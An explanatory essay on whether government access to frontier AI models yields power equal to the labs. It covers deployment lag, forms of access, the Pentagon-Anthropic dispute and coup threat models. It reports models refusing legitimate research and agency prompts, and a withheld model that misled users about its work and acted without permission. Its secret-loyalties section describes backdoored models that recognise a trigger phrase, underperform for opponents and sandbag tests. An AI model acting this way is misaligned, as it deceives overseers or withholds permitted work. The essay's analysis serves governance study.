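# Whether Equal Access to a Frontier Model Gives a Government Equal Power to the Lab That Built It

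## Why governments might be given the labs' best models, and what equal power could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The few companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known in the field as labs. Most governments do not build frontier models. They buy access or get it temporarily for testing, after the lab's own staff have already been using the model.

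Some proposals would give governments guaranteed access, meaning a standing right to use a lab's most capable models, including unreleased ones. The aim is to stop a few people inside a lab from using such a model unchecked. Whether having the same model would also give a government the same power as the lab is a separate and harder question.

### How insiders come to be ahead

A lab starts with a large neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training software has the network predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text and code, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Further training on worked problems and rated answers teaches the network to follow instructions and write programs. The lab saves versions during training, called checkpoints, and later ones are usually more capable. Before it sells the model, the lab adds safeguards: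 training to refuse certain requests, filters, and monitoring of what users do.

Running a trained model also takes computing power, which engineers call inference compute to distinguish it from the computing power used for training. They measure a model's input and output in tokens, each roughly a word or part of one, and the cost of running the model depends on how many it uses. For long tasks, the model also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

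A lab can use a model internally long before selling it, a practice called internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the most sensitive uses: AI research, engineering, producing training data, testing other models, and maintaining the lab's core infrastructure. Only some internal models are later released to the public. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all appear to have been used inside the labs before release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated.

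The deployment lag is the time between a lab's first internal use of a model and an outsider's first use. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4. The company decided who could use the model during that time, though testing a model is different from exploiting it for gain.

Insiders are the people within a lab who can use its models before anyone else, or with fewer limits. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, calls this "privileged access" and adds that it may extend to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves towards its users. The insiders' advantage may grow once models can carry out AI research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer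 on what labs would do with such models. Half expected labs to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One said a lab might train a large model, withhold it because it costs too much to run and because rivals could train copies on its output, and sell cheaper models derived from it. Others said that leaks, boasting and the need for revenue work against keeping models internal. This is thin evidence because it rests on the guesses of 20 people, though they know the industry well.

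### The case for sharing

The main argument for giving outsiders access to the labs' best models concerns the risk of coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that anyone who seizes a country needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and that these people can refuse. AI systems better than the top human experts could do much of that work instead. Davidson and his coauthors estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, provided each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does.

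Four capabilities worry them most: cyber offence, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. With superhuman skill in cyber offence, a small group could break into a military's autonomous weapons, disable some and turn the rest on the group's opponents. Similar skill in weapons design would let the group build its own force in secret, without workers who might raise the alarm. Strategy and persuasion work more slowly. They could help a leader win elections, find gaps in constitutional safeguards and remove the checks on his power one at a time.

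Rivals could hold one another back if everyone had these capabilities, but the authors expect fewer people to have access. Rising training costs will leave fewer labs at the frontier, and the first lab to automate AI research may increase its lead over the others. Lab employees have had "helpful-only" versions of models, which have few safeguards, months before the public gets a more restricted version. As models become more dangerous, the lab may also deny most employees access, yet a chief executive could still demand unmonitored use. Once AI systems do the research, fewer human researchers will need access.

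A small group might also conceal how good its models were. When the three authors wrote, no law required a lab to disclose publicly what its internal models could do. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice have since introduced duties to report to regulators on internal use. But according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, there is still no standard procedure for these reports.

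Lab executives are not the only suspects. Forethought puts heads of state and military officials beside them, so "the government" cannot simply be the safe pair of hands to which the model goes. A model that went only to a president's office would relocate the exclusive access and leave it exclusive. Hence the recommendation that labs share capabilities with several independent parties, including both the executive and the legislature, and with people from more than one political party. What to share, and with whom, varies by capability:

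| Capability | Who should have it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | No wide sharing | Several government bodies, from both the executive and the legislature, oversee development and use |
| Cyber | First those who secure critical systems, above all in the labs and the military; others later | Several parties monitor even defensive use |
| AI research and development | Employees from several teams, auditors, and testing bodies such as AI safety institutes | No small group holds a large lead through better models or more compute |
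| Strategy and general intellectual work, including persuasion | The public where possible; otherwise the lab's board, many employees, auditors, both branches of government, all parties, trusted foreign governments | Trusted parties get the same level of access as the head of state and the lab's executives |

The recommendation is therefore much narrower than "give the government the model". For weapons, officials mainly get oversight. For AI research, the table favours people who test or audit models. Only the last row calls for something like full operational use by both branches of government, meaning that agencies use the model for their own work rather than to test what it can do. Where a lab does not share a powerful capability, the paper recommends that trusted outsiders at least be able to monitor its use.

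The United States has no firm right of this kind. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government would preview certain models before any other outsider. The order calls this voluntary, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the word "voluntary" in inverted commas. The Next Web reported that the federal centre that tests models before release has no subpoena power and cannot compel disclosure.

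The coup argument rests on scenarios and on capabilities well beyond those of the models of April 2025, not on an experiment or a case. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent but called the number "very made up". He also found it much less clear that a head of state could take over through exclusive access alone. He thought the obvious use of such access would be to get advice on how to install obedient AI systems in the army and the civil service. Labs have exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in a lab's work to get it.

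The argument supports sharing models, but it does not establish that access makes a party the lab's equal, and Forethought gives reasons to doubt that it does. In the appendix, Forethought warns that rules against misuse remain important when people share a model but only a few control the inference compute needed to get the best out of it. Senior figures in a lab may be able to direct more of that compute to their own projects. Access is also only one of many proposed remedies, alongside limits on what AI systems will do for anyone, stronger security, and audits for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve one person.

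Legal authority matters too. Davidson told AXRP that if a head of state automated a government body, opponents could use their own AI systems for analysis and recommendations, but those systems would lack the formal authority to act. The same reasoning can also be applied to a lab, which cannot issue a warrant however good its model is.

### Match, withstand, overrule

"Equal power" could mean at least three things, and a government might have one without the others.

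A government matches a lab if it can produce as much with AI as the lab does. Suppose a lab has enough chips to search all of a country's tax and benefits software for security flaws in a week. The government matches the lab if its own staff, using the same model, can also finish that search in a week.

Withstanding a lab means being able to resist what it does with AI. A tax authority may withstand an attack by insiders if it has already repaired its worst flaws and can shut out an intruder and restore its records overnight, even though it could never have run that search in a week.

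A government can overrule a lab if it can make the lab stop or comply. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced them out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank that objects that the move lacked explicit authority from Congress. The administration needed a legal instrument and a company that would obey, not a better model than Anthropic's. The case is limited, though, because it is easier to check whether the public can access a model than what a lab's own staff do with it in private.

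If guaranteed access is meant to prevent a takeover, a government may not need to match the lab. It has to deter an attempt or make it fail, and being able to withstand or overrule the lab can be enough for that. Bank supervisors, for example, overrule banks by closing them, even though they could not run those banks at a profit.

Davidson's account of how coups succeed supports the same conclusion. Drawing on political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, he told AXRP that plotters win by persuading everyone in uniform that they have already won. A tenth of an army can do this if the rest are unsure what their colleagues think, but two thirds who know that they agree will defeat the remaining third. Defenders can therefore do much of what is necessary by keeping their communications working and showing that they are resisting, which they can do with less AI than the attackers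 have. However, historical coups depended on human soldiers, and Davidson worries most about scenarios in which machines have replaced them.

The three abilities also overlap more in practice than in theory. A government can overrule only what it knows about, and insiders may hide their best models. Withstanding a lab may also require nearly matching it in particular fields. Forethought warns, for example, that auditors could miss a hidden loyalty because their own AI is weaker than the lab's. A president strong enough to overrule a lab may also be strong enough to demand its model for himself on grounds of national security. A citizen worried about coups would therefore welcome more power to overrule labs only if courts and legislators shared it.

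### One model, unequal results

Even if a government wants to match a lab, the model is only part of what determines performance. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were concerned that tests before release may understate what people can later get a model to do. But if one model can yield different capabilities depending on who uses it, a lab and a government could also get different capabilities from the same model.

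They distinguish three main sources. Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model runs, such as by letting it reason for longer or try many answers in parallel, so a party that can pay for more tokens may solve problems that the other fails to solve with the same weights. Systems gain comes from what engineers add after the standard training, such as tools, elaborate instructions or teams of cooperating copies, so a party that builds these poorly will get less out of the same model. Asset gain comes from combining the model with things its developers do not have, such as classified data, government-held expertise or specialised hardware, and it can put a government ahead of the lab that trained the model. OpenAI acknowledges this in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, which credits the US government with capabilities "no private company can replicate",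 including classified intelligence.

These gains often work together. An AI agent that searches for software flaws needs good tools to recognise a flaw and a lot of inference compute to test many possible attacks.

One objection is that the base model still limits what any system built on it can do, so access to the newest model would matter more than anything a government could add to an older one. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, since many of the best-known demonstrations of systems gain used models at or near the frontier. They reply that better models raise what people can achieve with scaffolds and extra compute, so more parties become capable of dangerous things even if the maximum capability stays the same. They offer no estimate of asset gain for governments, though it is the kind of gain most likely to favour a state. The assets are restricted, and outsiders cannot run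 the test.

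## What a government receives, and who controls its copy

In June 2026 Anthropic had two versions of one model in use, Mythos and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). A government with a right to "Anthropic's best model" might get Mythos or only Fable 5. If it got Mythos, it might use the model on servers where Anthropic could withdraw it, or hold a copy on a classified network that Anthropic could not reach.

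### Four forms of access

A government can have access only for testing, where its staff give the model questions and tasks for a limited time, usually on the lab's machines. It can buy a hosted service, which agencies use for daily work while the lab or a cloud company runs the model. The lab can instead supply a copy that runs in a government cloud or on a classified network. Or the government can hold the weights on its own hardware, with the right to inspect and retrain them.

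| Form of access | Who can change the model | Who can limit its use | Who can log its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | The lab | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Hosted service | The lab | The lab, through safeguards and terms of use | The lab or the cloud company | The lab or the cloud company; an agency can also block its own staff |
| Copy in a government cloud or classified network | The lab trains replacements, and the government decides whether to install them | The lab, through training and contract; the government, through its own rules | The government and its contractors | The government and the contractors that run the platform |
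| Weights on government hardware | The government | The government, apart from licence terms and whatever the lab trained into the model | The government | The government |

The most detailed public account of a government copy is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's cases against the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Once a model is running there, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

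Anthropic also cannot patch Claude Gov the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. Before approving the replacement, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with set baselines and human answers. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models, but later dropped the claim. Because the Pentagon had every incentive to prove that claim, the account given here is about as reliable as evidence from a lawsuit can be.

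Anthropic could still limit the Pentagon's use by contract. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical way to enforce either ban.

Hosted services work differently. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government before the CDC could use the model properly.

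A copy that the lab cannot change becomes outdated as the lab develops newer versions. In late April 2026, the Pentagon still had Claude in highly sensitive systems but was not getting the latest updates, according to Axios' *Scoop*, a report on White House plans to bring Anthropic back.

Civilian agencies did not know which version of Mythos they would get, if any. On 14 April 2026 Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House budget office, emailed Cabinet departments about the model. He wrote that his office was working with AI companies and the intelligence community on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies", but he did not commit to a release or give a date. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's account of the email in *US government works to give agencies use of Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI*.

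The effect of a modification depends on what it changes. The Treasury wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its own software. Extra logging would hardly have affected that work, but weaker cyber skills could have made the model useless for it. The limits were also partly the government's choice, since the budget office was helping to set them.

### Why outsiders get less than insiders

*Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 blog post, gives a useful list of the ways in which outsiders can end up with worse access than insiders. *Model access for third-parties* is mainly about safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, and its author ranks five causes by how much harm they are likely to do:

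1. Non-release: the lab never offers its best model, or offers it only to selected partners such as the military.
2. Deployment lag: insiders have the model first.
3. Safeguards: outsiders face refusals and other restrictions that do not bind insiders.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders cannot afford to run the model as much as insiders do, or the lab caps their use.
5. Elicitation: insiders can use methods such as fine-tuning to get more out of the model for their own tasks.

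The post sets governments aside because they probably have leverage over labs that other outsiders lack, though it lists the American and British testing bodies and the EU's AI Office as possible outsiders. It also expresses some worry about a government having much better access than the public.

The ranking would be different for a government with guaranteed access. That right would solve the problem of non-release, provided the government knew the model existed, but it would not by itself settle the other four. Lag and cost depend on how fast models improve and how much computing power each side has, but a government could negotiate safeguards and fine-tuning as terms of access.

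The author gave three reasons for expecting safeguards to matter little. External safety researchers had not, as far as the author knew, complained that refusals were blocking their work. Labs might also impose safeguards on their own staff to guard against rogue employees or misbehaving models. Finally, labs could verify who their customers are and give trusted outsiders a less restricted version. But the author thought safeguards might still become one of the biggest obstacles within a year.

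Several readers replied that the safeguards were already an obstacle. One who works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their users, called cyber safeguards "a huge issue" for the work, even on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. That reader understood that Fable refused a wider range of it. A researcher at Forethought who had used Fable for about five days found that it blocked strategy research "reasonably often". The research involved reviewing documents and thinking problems through, and the researcher suspected that filters meant to stop biological misuse caused some of the refusals. Someone at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote that permanent Fable safeguards would be "pretty bad" for measuring how well models do AI research.

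These anecdotes come from a few people who chose to comment, so they don't measure how often refusals occur. They do show that the author's first reason was out of date. The second reason should do little to reassure anyone worried about a coup, because the insiders who matter most are executives who might exempt themselves.

Identity checks are more promising for a government than for a small charity because an agency can easily prove who it is. Commenters pointed to programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that let organisations apply for fewer cyber restrictions, though one knew of no equivalent for AI research. Another commenter said METR has stated publicly that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access, without the usual safeguards, to test GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Testers may therefore see abilities that paying customers do not. An agency with only the customer version could read an accurate report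 on what the model can do and be unable to reproduce the results.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes its weights. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that outsiders will lose little without it. Labs already train their internal models thoroughly for tasks such as coding and cybersecurity, and the paper expects much of this skill to carry over to other people's tasks. Policy work or conceptual research might benefit less, but according to the paper, giving outsiders the labs' training methods probably wouldn't fix that. It recommends that outsiders instead write tests and practice tasks, and let the labs train models to do well on them.

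That is sensible advice for a tax authority, whose rules are public. It is harder for an intelligence agency to follow, because its best examples may be intercepted messages or reports from agents, which it cannot send to a lab. The agency could instead train a copy on its own network if it had the legal right and the staff. The argument is stronger for work on software flaws, since labs already train models to do it.

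The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, seems to have relied on Anthropic's staff for help with Mythos. Anthropic placed about six engineers inside the agency to guide its use of the model and customise it for particular applications, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this. "Customise" may mean adding instructions and tools rather than changing the weights, but either way the agency had help from a company whose power it might one day have to check.

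One commenter on the blog post distinguished using a model from studying it. Someone studying a model may want to fine-tune it, look inside it, or write the start of its answer to see how it continues. Fine-tuning matters more for studying a model because an auditor can use it to bring out abilities that ordinary tests miss. The commenter acknowledged that a fine-tuning service could leak a lab's trade secrets and make misuse easier. But labs will want to rely less on trusting their own employees, and the protections they build to do so should make outside access safer too.

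### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

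Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that officials would have had to call the company in real time to get one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, defended the Pentagon's position after it lost in court. Thayer said in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates uncertainty in operations.

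A lab could restrict a hosted model in the middle of a battle, which is a serious worry. It is much less serious for Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not have seen or stopped the Pentagon breaking the two bans. The Pentagon presumably wanted the bans removed because its contractors had agreed to them and because it needed Anthropic's consent to get the next model.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors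 from doing any business with the company.

Agencies cut off their own access within days, so Anthropic did not have to switch anything off. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform.

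The same purchasing agency had agreed in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of government. This is a weakness in any plan to spread access among independent parties, because if Congress and the courts get their models through an executive agency, a president who wants exclusive access may be able to interrupt the supply.

Two other Pentagon suppliers, OpenAI and Google, accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for classified work, though Axios noted that both claimed their agreements respected the two limits Anthropic wanted. Broader terms are not clearly better for preventing coups. Forethought recommends that government contracts forbid using AI to help with a coup, but it has more confidence in technically enforced terms because a leader cannot remove them alone. Claude Gov's usage terms were not technically enforced in this way.

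Anthropic fought the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found no evidence of a risk of sabotage by an adversary, which the law in question required. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

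The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges disagreed over whether the law required bad intent. The dissenting judge thought it did, but the majority held that a reasonable fear of the model failing during an operation was enough. The majority treated Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, apparently the CDC, as evidence.

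By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates. The argument about updates is weak if the Pentagon tests and approves every replacement model. The one about training is stronger, but it applies to every lab that supplies a finished model, including those the Pentagon chose instead.

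Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it in October, arguing that the ruling could discourage labs from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

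### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it was using Mythos in April 2026, a month after the designation. By 24 June, parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the loss to White House restrictions rather than a decision by Anthropic to drop the agency as a customer.

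The likely cause was the same export-control order that ended public access to Fable and Mythos. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic believed that officials had acted after learning of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. The company disagreed with the order but shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

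The lab therefore cut off the access itself, but only because the government made it do so. The supply-chain designation probably did not end the access directly, because the NSA had kept using Mythos for weeks while the designation was in force. The designation was part of the wider conflict, however, and may have made it harder to arrange an exception for the NSA.

Some NSA units lost the model, which also suggests that they depended on a service Anthropic could turn off. A copy like Claude Gov would have kept running unless officials had ordered the units to stop using it. A legal right to Mythos might not have helped, since the restriction came from the NSA's own government. Allied governments were worse off. Their officials are foreign nationals, so an American order could end their access even if Anthropic wanted to keep serving them.

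### Secret loyalties

A government could avoid every problem described so far and still have a model that serves the lab better. If hidden training had made the model secretly loyal to the lab's chief executive, the executive and the government could run the same weights and get different help.

Suppose that a government and the lab's chief executive both ask a model to find flaws in the software that controls a country's power grid. The model recognises the chief executive from a secret phrase and reports all ten flaws, but it reports only nine to the government. Forethought warns of this kind of selective underperformance, and says that a secretly loyal model could also give bad technical and strategic advice to opponents of the person it serves. Such a model could also deliberately do badly in official tests, so that the government would underestimate the lab's capabilities.

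Training a sophisticated loyalty of this sort into a prominent model would be hard at present, because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. Models can already learn to deceive users about their intentions, and researchers have built "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them, but Forethought considers the known deception basic and easy to discover. The danger grows if AI systems take over AI research. A chief executive could then order obedient systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors with no human engineer involved.

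No public evidence shows that any lab has done this to a model it supplied to a government. The Pentagon raised the possibility of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude but produced no evidence. Forethought acknowledges that methods of detection may improve as fast as methods of concealment. Even so, a government that relies on a model to defend it against the lab's leaders has reason to check whether the model was built to serve those leaders.

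### Several suppliers, audits and holding the weights

Buying from several labs is the simplest protection. An agency could give the same software to models from two companies and compare the flaws they find, which could reveal whether one model had concealed a flaw. If one supplier withdrew, or the government fell out with it, the agency could use another. By May 2026 the Pentagon had signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to TechSpot.

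An agency can check one model's work against another's only if the models are about equally good. If one lab is far ahead, its model may find flaws that no other model can, and the agency will not know what the model has left out. Forethought fears that such a lab could become the main supplier of military AI and the only organisation with enough expertise to vet it. Having several suppliers also would not have preserved access to Mythos in June, because only Anthropic made it.

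Forethought wants auditors to go beyond comparing answers and examine the model itself, its training data and the code used to train it. According to the California ruling, the Pentagon's tests of Claude Gov checked how each model responded to realistic prompts. Such tests can expose a model that often refuses or makes mistakes, but could easily miss one that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

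Auditors therefore need AI that is not much weaker than the lab's and access to training records, which labs guard closely. They also need to start early, because by the time a military inspects a model it wants to buy, the lab's internal systems may already be compromised and may have worked hard to help the new model pass.

Holding the weights would give a government the most control over its copy. The lab could not switch the model off, change it or watch how officials used it. The government's engineers could study the model's internal workings, retrain it for classified work and try to remove unwanted refusals. The government could keep using the model during a dispute with the lab, although a contract might still limit what officials were allowed to do.

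A government that received the model's weights would get any secret loyalty in them too. Retraining might weaken that loyalty or leave it intact without anyone knowing. The government would also need its own chips and engineers, would have to protect another site from thieves, and would still depend on the lab for newer models. If only the president's staff controlled the machines holding the weights, officials could run the model without safeguards or outside monitoring.

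## Newer checkpoints and AI that helps build AI

A government that holds a model's weights still needs the lab for the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to its first customers on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. An agency that took three months to approve the first model would still have been reviewing it when the second came out. The lab's own staff are further ahead because they can use versions that never reach customers.

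### From training run to release

A training run produces a series of checkpoints over weeks or months, and engineers test the more promising ones as they appear. Once a checkpoint looks useful, staff start using it while other teams add safeguards, bring in outside testers and prepare a release. Training continues during this time, on the same model or a successor, so the lab usually has a later checkpoint by the time a customer gets this one.

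The lab also has the base model, which is the network after it has learned to predict text and before the further training that turns it into a product. The lab can train this base model in several ways, discard a version that turns out badly and try again. A customer who gets only the finished product cannot do this.

OpenAI was using an internal version of Astra at least 33 days before the model's first release. On 1 August, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted OpenAI as saying it had set "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" to work on ten unsolved mathematical problems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the first release, to a limited set of organisations, to 3 September. The actual lag must be longer because OpenAI needed time to find and check the proofs before announcing them.

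Some of the delay came from safety work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 7 August it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards for the model's cyber skills. A White House official said the company had told the administration voluntarily. At least one government body had access to the model before customers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government. AISI's access was for testing and did not put Astra into use in any British ministry.

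*Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and that this lag will grow because models will need more vetting and governments, which are slow, will have more say over releases. Labs' desire for revenue, however, gives them a reason to release sooner. If the guess is right, a government that reviews models before release will lengthen the lag for everyone else, and for itself too if its agencies wait for the commercial version.

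### Models that stayed inside OpenAI

The best public evidence of a gap comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from an "internal frontier model" that customers could not use. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took roughly as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot.

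OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company had already credited the model in September with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's list of releases from 22 September to 4 November doesn't describe any product as the mathematics model, so insiders seem to have had sole access to it for at least five weeks.

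The quality of the manuscripts is still uncertain. OpenAI withdrew three of them on 7 October because of a sign error and revised another 14, according to Retraction Watch's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not whether the result is new or matters to anyone. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reported that a senior colleague of the writer tried to read one paper on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible.

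Even if most of the results hold up, a government could not use them to work out how far behind it was, because OpenAI published no comparison with Astra on the same 4,000 problems. Astra, the released model, might have solved a large share of them or hardly any. By the beginning of August it had produced ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI estimated that each cost less than $2,000, but Willison pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many attempts had failed. Any government could afford three hours of computing per result, which suggests that the model matters more here than the budget, but only running Astra on the same problems could show this.

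OpenAI has announced results from unreleased models several times before. In July 2025 one scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how an internal model attempted all ten research problems in the First Proof challenge in February 2026. In May another model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says this happened while staff were evaluating the model. These announcements are a biased sample because the lab chose what to publicise, and insiders would not have published results they wanted to hide.

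State agencies have a direct interest in some of this work because encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI claimed new results for Astra in fields including lattice cryptography. Anthropic had spent $100,000 on tokens finding cryptographic weaknesses with Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Insiders with such a model a month early could learn of a weakness in a cipher before the agencies that rely on that cipher.

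OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. It had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs alone. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without permission or used outside tools when that was risky. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models.

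Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe inside the lab too. She said "we have an extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, 2026), but did not say what bar a model must clear before staff can use it. The day after cancelling Astra's release, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence".

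A government with a right only to released models would have received nothing from GPT-6.1 Astra, while OpenAI kept the base model and whatever it learned from the failure. With a right to the unreleased version, the government would have received an assistant that sometimes misreported its own work, which no agency should want on a live network. The base model was probably more valuable than the unreleased version, but only to someone with the means to train it further.

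### What a lag costs

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every D months, an outsider whose model is L months older than the insiders' is behind by a factor of 2^(L/D). *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) both put D at about four months. At that rate, the factor is 1.7 for a three-month lag and 2.8 for a six-month lag. If the insiders' model could handle 28-hour tasks, a model six months older would handle tasks of about ten hours.

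| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

Astra's minimum lag of 33 days corresponds to a factor of about 1.2. The lag is longer for a government that installs its own copies, because each copy falls further behind after it is installed. If a classified network gets a new model every six months, and each model is three months old when installed, the lag grows from three months to nine before the next replacement, and the factor rises from 1.7 to 4.8.

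How much power a lab gains from a model that can complete longer tasks depends on the work. Much government work consists of short tasks that both models can do, so the lag barely matters there. An attack on a well-defended network may need a long chain of steps that only the newer model can complete, in which case a small difference in task length determines whether the attack succeeds. People can also make up part of the difference by splitting a long job into pieces and checking each one. Task length has been measured mainly on software work, and it doesn't account for how many copies of a model each side can run. A defender that has already fixed its worst security flaws may withstand attacks from a model well ahead of its own.

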